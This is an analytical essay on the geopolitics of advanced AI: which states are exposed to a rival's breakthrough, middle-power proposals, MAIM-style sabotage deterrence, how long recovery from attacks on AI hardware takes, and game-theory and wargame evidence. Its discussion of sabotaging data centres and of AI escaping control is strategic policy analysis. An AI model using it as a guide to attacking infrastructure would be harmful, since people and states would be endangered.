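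China would probably do little to stop a friendly state's AI project. It tolerated a North Korean nuclear bomb on its border because it feared the collapse of the North Korean government more, and in the 1980s it helped Pakistan build a bomb.

China's contributions to other countries' security are a poor guide to how it would respond to an American AI project, which would frighten it more than any other country's. Its peacekeeping and naval escorts show what it will contribute when its survival is not in question. In 1950, when China believed American forces advancing through North Korea threatened its own territory, it went to war with the United States, which had nuclear weapons when China had none. By its official count, China lost more than 197,000 soldiers. It is now much richer and has more to lose from such a war, and its leaders may not see a data centre in Texas as they saw an army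 approaching the Yalu River. But if they did, they would be acting to protect themselves, and they would have little reason to stop their own AI project afterwards.

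## Which states are exposed to a rival's AI breakthrough

Most states have no AI project comparable with China's or America's, so they could lose a great deal from a breakthrough by either country and have no say in it. How much they would lose depends only partly on their location.

Because a cyberattack can reach any country while most missiles have a limited range, distance affects a state's exposure to retaliation more than its exposure to the threat. For the threat, five other conditions probably matter more than proximity, one of Walt's four sources:

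- The state is on bad terms with the leading developer's government. It may not help that the developer is a private firm. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American power.
- Its hospitals, banks and power stations run on digital systems with weaknesses that an AI could find.
- It has no secure nuclear deterrent. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear state, a rival must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to something it could bear, which is very hard if even a few warheads might survive. Against a state with no warheads, it can skip this step.
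- It has no access to comparable AI, which it could otherwise use to find and repair its own weaknesses first.
- It has a territorial dispute that a stronger rival could settle by force.

The conditions tend to occur together, since a government that is hostile to the leader is unlikely to get the leader's best AI.

### Who heard first about the weak cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, so they affect every network that uses these methods, in any country. A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies say the new American standards for it do not share the weaknesses.

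Governments heard about the problem at different times. In *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Constantin (2026) relays a report that the companies began private talks that summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work.

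Britain learned of the discovery from the Americans. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was told through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, could therefore confirm on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He saw no immediate threat, and he referred to the NSA any questions about who had made the discovery.

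Everyone else had only a public warning on 2 December that did not identify the weak methods. The NSA did publish guidance telling the operators of America's most sensitive networks to remove several kinds of encryption, some of them widely used on websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) understood that the experts who knew more had sworn to keep it secret. In *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 胡 (2026) correctly deduced from the plurals "companies" and "discoveries" in the American statements that more than one company had found something, but this would not tell a Chinese bank which systems to replace first.

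Chinese intelligence may know much more than Chinese newspapers report, and American officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. China can also look for flaws itself. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China used Chinese models to help find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computing advances. Those researchers published their results, but a government could keep such a discovery secret, which might leave American networks exposed.

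A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why an early warning is valuable. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must stay secret, *y* the years a state needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until an enemy can break the old kind. The state is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. Suppose a diplomatic secret must last ten years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, so *y*, the time the replacement takes, is about half a year for them, and the secret is safe if an attack is more than ten and a half years away. Britain's timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems, which makes *y* about four years, so the attack would have to be more than fourteen years away. Many British systems will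 move sooner, and Whitehouse said that about 70% of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But a state that nobody has warned may not know that *z*, the time until an attack, has fallen, and so may not hurry.

### Six states compared

The table applies the five conditions to six states, assuming that the developer keeps control of its AI and that governments' intentions stay roughly as they are. The entries are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and another analyst could fairly move several up or down a step.

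| State | Loss from an American breakthrough | Loss from a Chinese breakthrough | What it could do | Retaliation to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Low | Very high | Withhold advanced chips | Chinese blockade or invasion |
| Russia | High | Moderate | Cyberattack, sabotage, nuclear threats | American military or cyber response; lost trade with China |
| India | Low to moderate | High | Close its market, join trade controls | Border clashes, lost supplies |
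| Japan | Low | High | Withhold chipmaking machines and materials | Lost supplies; missiles in a war |
| Britain | Low | Moderate | Cyber operations, intelligence, AI testing | Chinese cyberattack; lost American help |
| United Arab Emirates | Low | Low to moderate | Withhold money, land and electricity | Lost chips and American protection |

Taiwan has the most to lose from a Chinese breakthrough. China claims its territory, Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and no treaty obliges the United States to defend it. But its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so it could slow an American or Chinese project more than any other small state could. It already restricts sales to Huawei. However, Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and keeps only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade would hurt it quickly. It also has little reason to use its chips against an American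 project, because only the United States is likely to defend it.

Russia is on bad terms with the United States and has no comparable AI, but it has thousands of nuclear warheads. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, an American breakthrough would mainly reduce Russia's influence. If he is wrong, Russia would lose most of what makes it a great power. Russia might respond by automating nuclear decisions rather than attacking anything. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they give the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation would require much less of Russia than stopping an American project, but it would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. China is friendlier, but Russia depends heavily on trade with it, and a much stronger China could demand a lot in return.

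India and Japan both have territorial disputes with China. Fighting on India's border with China killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020. India has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia, which in principle makes them easier to find. It could do little to a Chinese AI project directly, and it depends on China for many of the ingredients in its medicines. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on America's, but its firms dominate the supply of several materials that every advanced chip factory needs. China has retaliated against Japan before. In 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months.

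Britain has no territorial dispute with either leader. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, and usually only one submarine is at sea, so AI that could find submarines would endanger Britain's deterrent sooner than Russia's, because Russia also has missiles on land. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to AI that finds old weaknesses, and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In November 2026 somebody attacked the systems of the government department that pays benefits, and the prime minister said the speed of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

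The Emirates' territorial dispute is with Iran, over three islands in the Gulf. The danger to the Emirates from a Chinese breakthrough is mostly indirect, because Iran might get the technology. Iran could download it if Chinese developers kept publishing their models' trained parameters.

Five of the six states have more to lose from a Chinese breakthrough than from an American one. If these judgements are right, the leading project, which is American, has few determined opponents besides China and Russia, and either would risk nuclear war by attacking it.

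The "low" entries depend on trust in the United States. Patell and Guest doubt that American promises would survive a large gain in power, and add that such power may change its holders' aims. In January 2026 President Trump threatened Denmark, Britain and six other European countries with tariffs for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, but Denmark had learned that a stronger ally may also seek its territory.

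### Data centres as targets

A state that hosts another country's AI infrastructure may become less exposed to a rival's AI breakthrough but more exposed to retaliation. The Emirates got easier access to American chips, and the American data centres there also gave Iran a target.

Amazon confirmed in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its sites in the Emirates, and attributed the damage at its Bahrain site to a strike nearby. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did more damage. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. A multinational company could do that fairly easily, but a local bank might not be able to if the law required it to keep its data in the country. Amazon's updates don't show whether Iran wanted to hurt American computing in particular or just a prominent American company.

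OpenAI and its partners are building a larger target, Stargate UAE, a group of data centres near Abu Dhabi that would draw a gigawatt of power. They announced it in May 2025, and Iran threatened to attack it in April 2026. Destroying it would barely slow American AI, because most of America's computing power is at home, beyond the range of Iran's missiles. The UAE would suffer the attack because it hosts the part of the American AI industry that a weaker enemy can reach. China can strike much further away, but it too might prefer to hit an American data centre in a third country, since an attack on American soil would be more likely to start a nuclear war.

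Hosting gives the United States another reason to defend the host. The Emirates may have counted on this, but in 2026 American protection did not stop Iran from attacking them.

### Protecting oneself instead of stopping the rival

Exposed states can also protect themselves, rather than stop a rival's project or wait for someone else to stop it. A state that replaces its weak encryption is safer whether or not its neighbours do the same, so it has no reason to free ride. The public response to the cryptographic discoveries was almost entirely of this kind. The American and British governments told organisations to change their encryption, and no foreign government appears to have publicly demanded that the companies stop their research.

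A state can only partly protect itself, since new encryption won't stop a missile that an AI helped to design. Self-protection may also make the state less willing to contribute to common action, because it has already spent money on its own safety and has less to fear.

### Proposals for middle powers

Middle powers are states with some weight in the world but much less than the United States or China. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to work together, and said that democracies should cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies.)

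*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and three co-authors, proposes a more drastic plan. Middle powers would sign an agreement without waiting for the great powers. Members would give up superintelligence themselves, let others verify this, and use trade restrictions against states that kept pursuing it. The pressure on a great power would grow as more states joined.

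Existing laws suggest that middle powers are far from this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules for general-purpose AI in the European Union and 19 other places that host no leading developer. Sixteen of the twenty had rules on at least three of the four subjects it covered (risk assessment, independent evaluation, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents), but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on their findings.

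The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks middle powers have misjudged what they can achieve. He argues that international rules can't bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity, and that enforcing European rules against the leading American developers is politically fragile. He thinks middle powers should govern how people use AI in their own countries. Researchers at the British think tank Chatham House are also doubtful, and expect serious coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can manage it.

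Laws are an incomplete guide to leverage, though. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea between them supply the machines, materials, processors and memory that advanced AI chips need. Together they could stop new supplies to either great power, which would make them a plausible k-group for trade denial. But all four rely on American military protection. They can act together against China with American support, as some already have, but acting against the United States would mean risking that protection to stop a project they mostly don't fear.

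### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan more detail. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes his warning that AI able to build itself without human control is bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

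1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

As announced, the Compact doesn't limit how powerful an AI anyone may build or penalise governments that ignore it. Because it mainly addresses loss of control, Britain can rely on persuasion, which keeps its spending low. Britain has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The latest budget provides £500 million, about £7 per person, for testing AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

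Testing suits a middle power because its findings are close to a best-shot good, meaning that if one capable institute finds a dangerous flaw, every government can use the result. But somebody else has to act on that result, and the institute depends on developers for access to their models before release.

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China could each block the Compact or weaken it. Gold reports that President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, found that his administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI policy. Washington might accept a statement of principles, particularly one that resembles what American companies have already promised, but it seems much less likely to accept outside inspectors with real powers.

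### Following a leader instead

Many exposed states could reasonably decide to stay close to one of the leaders. Britain's early briefing on cryptography is one benefit of doing so, along with chips, military protection and a chance to influence the leader privately. Opposing the leader would put these benefits at risk and, if Leicht is right about how little middle powers can achieve, would gain these states almost nothing.

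Britain's history also shows the weakness of depending on American technology. British scientists helped the United States to build the first atomic bombs, and the two governments had agreed to go on sharing the technology after the war. In 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended most of that sharing. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it first tested in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. A state that depended on American AI might not have six years to catch up if the United States cut off its access.

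### If loss of control threatens everyone

The comparison so far depends on developers keeping control of their AI. If they lost control, hostility and territorial disputes would hardly matter, and Taiwan and the United States might be in equal danger. On one view, no state would then be especially motivated to pay for restraint, because none stands out as the one that should.

Equal danger does make it harder to settle who should act. It does not make the danger smaller for any state, however, and states that face the same harm can still differ in what they hope to gain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers lose control, which would cost each state 100. If they keep control, the developing state gains 20, an ally with good access to the AI gains 12, and an outsider gains 2. Then:

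- the developing state expects 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so it continues
- the ally expects 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 0.8, so it barely approves
- the outsider expects 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −8.2, so it wants the project stopped

The states most opposed to the project would therefore be those that expect the smallest share of its benefits, and they are often the least able to stop it. The leader can also weaken the opposition by sharing the benefits. If it raised the outsider's gain from 2 to 12, the outsider would no longer object, even though the chance of disaster would be the same.

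## What one great power can do alone against another's AI project

The states that most want to stop a rival's AI project are often the least able to do so. The United States and China are exceptions, because each has the spies, weapons and money to attack the other's project. But a government willing to accept the consequences may still fail, and a low chance of success limits how much it should risk.

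### How much retaliation a long shot can justify

By the earlier inequality, a state acts if *p* · *v* + *g* > *c* + *r*. Suppose a great power values stopping its rival's project at 100 and expects a private gain of 20, perhaps from a longer lead for its own AI. The operation costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of success. Then:

- the expected benefit is 0.2 × 100 + 20 = 40
- subtracting the cost of 10 leaves 30, so the state acts only if it expects retaliation of less than 30

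Without the private gain, the limit would be 10. Between nuclear powers, most of the expected harm from retaliation is the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the harm it would do. If a nuclear war would do the state 1,000 units of harm, ten times its gain from success, even a 3% chance of war would make the operation not worth attempting.

Each further attempt costs another 10 and risks retaliation again. If the first attempt has already brought the private gain, a second is worth making only if the state expects retaliation of less than 10. Yet the state would need four attempts for a better than even chance of success if the odds stayed the same, and they would probably get worse because the target would learn from each attack.

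### Detecting a decisive project

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how a government could mistakenly attack a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for ordinary cloud services, or miss a new method that puts the rival far ahead. Spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can judge algorithms. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

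*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and suggests a clearer warning sign. Its main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this point gradually, because each new model does a little more of the research. There may therefore be no single step that justifies an attack.

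Recent evidence supports the objection. In autumn 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic while it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with much less information, and might start a war if it was wrong.

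The target could solve this problem by letting inspectors in, and under MAIM the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade it to. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't make a believable threat against the project without seeing inside it, and it needs that threat to get inspectors in. The state could instead threaten something else the target values, but that would extend the dispute beyond AI.

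Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't need to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. A state could also use small acts of sabotage to warn the target that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

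Their reply works better for deterrence than for an attack. A vague threat may make the target cautious, but the state that made the threat must still decide when to carry it out. Progress in AI research is also neither sudden nor obvious, unlike the collapse of a power grid. If progress did become sudden, Arnold fears that each side would want to strike first because it expected the other to do the same.

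In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney is more hopeful about detection. He thinks China could follow American projects fairly well because the companies' security is weak. But he adds that it is much harder to predict what a new technology will do than to spy on its development, and that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore have an accurate picture of the American project and still see no reason to stop it.

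### Doing damage that lasts

Michael Mazarr objects that neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons, but his objection applies to physical attacks. Cyber sabotage could reach more places, though MIRI doubts that it would reach enough of them. Even Stuxnet damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it might have hit, and those were similar machines in one plant. An AI developer can use different kinds of chips at sites run by different companies, and can cut the power when something goes wrong.

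The target also doesn't have to start over, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and watch its performance closely, so they can return to the last good copy. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the owner could move the work to another site, rebuild the damaged one or go underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are still difficult to hide or harden, and that powerful states could block the supply of new chips for months or years. These are good reasons to expect sabotage to slow a project, at least for now, but weaker reasons to expect it to stop one.

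Copying makes a project harder to stop, but it also lets a state that is behind steal the leader's model instead of destroying it. Theft would narrow the gap and reduce the danger of domination. It would not help a third state that feared losing control of AI, because two governments would then have the dangerous model. The thief might also lack the chips to make full use of it.

### Why destroying chips may buy less time than it seems

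An attack on hardware buys less time if the target can soon do the same work with fewer chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what AI models can do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. McCandlish expects progress to speed up even if training runs don't grow much, because AI is taking over more of the research into algorithms.

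Researchers measure these savings by tracking how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that this requirement fell by a factor of about 3 each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025, included improvements made after the main stage of training, and found a yearly factor of 16 to 60.

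Suppose an attack destroys part of a state's computing power and the state never replaces it. The table shows how long algorithms would have to improve before the surviving chips could train a model as good as the one all the chips could have trained on the day of the attack.

| Computing power destroyed | Requirement falls 3× a year | Falls 16× a year | Falls 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
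| 90% | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 99% | 50 months | 20 months | 13 months |

For example, a state that has lost 90% of its chips needs the requirement to fall tenfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, that takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

These times are probably too short, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. If *K* fell by 90% and *L* stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35% of its former pace. The recovery times in the middle row would nearly triple, from 25 months to almost six years and from 7 months to 19. Research labour would also fall if many researchers were AIs running on the same chips. Kaplan likewise thinks computing power is still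 perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The fastest rates may also overstate how quickly a leader could progress after an attack, because they describe how quickly developers match a level that some model has already reached, which is easier than advancing beyond it. But a real target would replace some of its chips and could use methods that others had published. Destroying hardware would therefore delay the target, but perhaps by only a year or two even if the attack were very successful. A state that wanted a longer delay would have to attack again or also deny the target new chips.

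A delay is worth less than a permanent stop. If a year's delay were worth 25 instead of 100 to the great power in the first example, the operation's expected benefit would fall from 40 to 25, and most of what remained would be private gain. The most retaliation the power could accept would fall from 30 to 15.

### Whether the threat would be enough

A state would rather not attack, and MAIM's main purpose is to make attacks unnecessary. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, then all at RAND, raised what may be the hardest problem for the proposal. If the penalty for an AI bid is losing the project, a government that gives up voluntarily loses about as much as one stopped by sabotage, so it may as well try.

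Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying has more drawbacks than this suggests. The government would have to pay for defences and might waste billions on a project that others then wrecked. Hardening the project and refusing to talk would also reveal its intentions, which would help other states justify stronger action. Even if the government kept going, it might avoid the most dangerous methods because those were most likely to provoke sabotage.

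This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow and shape the race. But it concedes a lot, because a government that thinks AI will decide who dominates the world may accept the extra expense. MIRI concludes that the saboteur would have to threaten things other than the AI project, which carries a much greater danger of general war.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which depends on a clear trigger, a visible attack, an obvious culprit and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on punishing an attacker afterwards, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They are right about this, but the saboteur might still be identified. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination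 later than nuclear war now.

Assuming the United States is the leader, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack in ways that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is fairly likely.

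Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, in their view, would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed a doctrine. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make attacks less likely. That may be true, but Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that an open doctrine of sabotage would lead each side to watch the other with near paranoia. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," as they are quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

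### Making an attack less necessary

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, share some information, and spend heavily on protecting their own infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A government can take such protective measures alone because it doesn't need its rival's permission.

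The main disagreement with MAIM is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields, so no state would gain complete control all at once. If he is right, a state that is behind has time to adapt. If AI research accelerates as sharply as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, better defences may be out of date before they are finished. Such defences also would not protect a country from a superintelligence that had escaped control.

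The leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest examine two main ways for the United States to do this. One is a costly signal, such as a public vow that would damage the country's reputation if a president broke it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if doing so benefited the United States, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

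The other way is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it very hard for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival even if it later wanted to. This would be more convincing because it wouldn't depend on future presidents keeping their word. Patell and Guest discuss, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI behaves. Delaney suggests that the AI would also have to block attempts to build a successor without the same rule, and he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. A rival would also need some way to check the rule.

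Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up may need reassurance only until it does. But reassurance would not change an attacker's private gain.

### What game theory can tell us

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, each side chooses once. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, and neither can gain by changing course alone.

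A prisoner's dilemma with made-up payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose each power gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other does, each power gets 1 more by sabotaging than by holding back, so both sabotage and end up with 1 instead of 3.

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because states that expect to meet again can usually reward cooperation. Perhaps a large enough breakthrough would leave the loser unable to punish the winner in later rounds.

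Root's last version adds risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its developers want. These can create conditions for cooperation. In the small example, suppose any sabotage leads to haste and secrecy that lower both powers' payoffs by 2. A power that sabotages a peaceful rival now gets 2 instead of 4, so it does better to hold back and get 3. But if it expects sabotage, it still prefers to retaliate, which gives it −1 rather than −2. Cooperation is now possible but not certain, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

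In Root's one-shot game, both great powers are willing to pay for sabotage, but AI development continues anyway, leaving both worse off. The model can show which incentives lead to that outcome, but the real payoffs are a matter of judgement.

An earlier RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), leaves sabotage out of its model. Two equal countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They speed up when they value being first more than they fear the added risks. When they fear the risks more, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so we can't use it to judge whether a determined rival could prevent AGI from being built.

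### When the leader pauses and the other state doesn't

Roussel and colleagues also leave out sabotage, but they let one state be ahead of the other. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. Four variables determine what it should do:

- the capability gap between the two states
- *W*, the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
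- *C*, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1
- *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence

A state compares the better odds of winning by racing with the added risk of catastrophe. Let *P* be the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the state behind will pause too only when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

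If *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the state behind will join the pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good (a *C* of at least about 3.7). If *W* were 0.7, the threshold would fall to about 2.3, because the state would lose less by letting the leader win.

The table applies all four of the model's thresholds with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1.

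| Cost of losing control, *C* | Evenly matched states | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other | Leader pauses, other state races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust, Subversion (only the state behind races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). Subversion is the most relevant to enforcement. When *C* is 2, the leader can be careful because it still has a 67% chance of winning against a racing opponent. The state behind accepts the danger of racing, which raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. A leader that had paused for safety would then have good reason to stop the weaker state's project, and other countries might support it more readily than if it were also racing.

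The calculation depends on an unusual definition of "pause", under which a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, only more slowly and safely. A real moratorium would prevent the leader from winning for as long as it lasted, so the leader would probably be less willing to accept one. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications: there are only two states, they choose once, and the race ends when one succeeds. They expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states.

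### What people did in RAND's exercises

Exercises can show how people reason when nobody has given them the payoffs. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play senior American national security officials who must advise the president during a crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

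The participants' advice depended on what they believed about AI. Those who thought whoever developed advanced AI first would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider actions that might destabilise relations with China, and wanted the government to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried most about the danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also had trouble judging the technical claims they were given, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

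RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times with different participants. It began with a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. A real government in that position might retaliate against an innocent state, or delay while it looked for the culprit.

These exercises support the earlier point that beliefs about AI strongly affect what a government will risk. But we can't infer from a few groups of people playing American officials how often a real president would choose sabotage, still less how Beijing would respond, and the players didn't have to live with the consequences. MIRI's evidence from two other exercises bears more directly on whether sabotage would work. In *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players often had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's projects. Both projects slowed down, but MIRI's analyst had not seen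 a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. This is only weak evidence, because the people who wrote and ran the games decided how well sabotage worked.

### Stopping a rival and restraining oneself

A great power has much more control over its own AI projects than over its rival's. It can inspect its own projects, order them to stop and punish anyone who disobeys, without fear of foreign retaliation. But if it stops them, it loses the benefits of its own AI and becomes vulnerable to domination if the rival continues.

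Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Sabotage may delay the rival instead, but the attacker's own project can still go wrong.

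The draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI, therefore starts with both the United States and China. The two would form an executive council and invite other states to join. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. States outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt a dangerous project if those measures failed.

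The two powers could put far more pressure on other countries together than apart. If only one of them threatened a third country, that country might turn to the other for protection, which it couldn't do if both wanted it to stop its AI project.

The earlier figures show why a great power might prefer such a deal to acting alone. Suppose the rival's consent raised the chance of success from 20% to 80% and removed the risk of retaliation, while the cost stayed at 10. The agreement would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, minus whatever the state gave up by ending its own AI bid. Acting alone would bring at most 30, even without retaliation, so the agreement is better if the state values its own bid at less than 40. A government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance would value its bid much more highly. Scher and colleagues also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025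 to agree to a halt.

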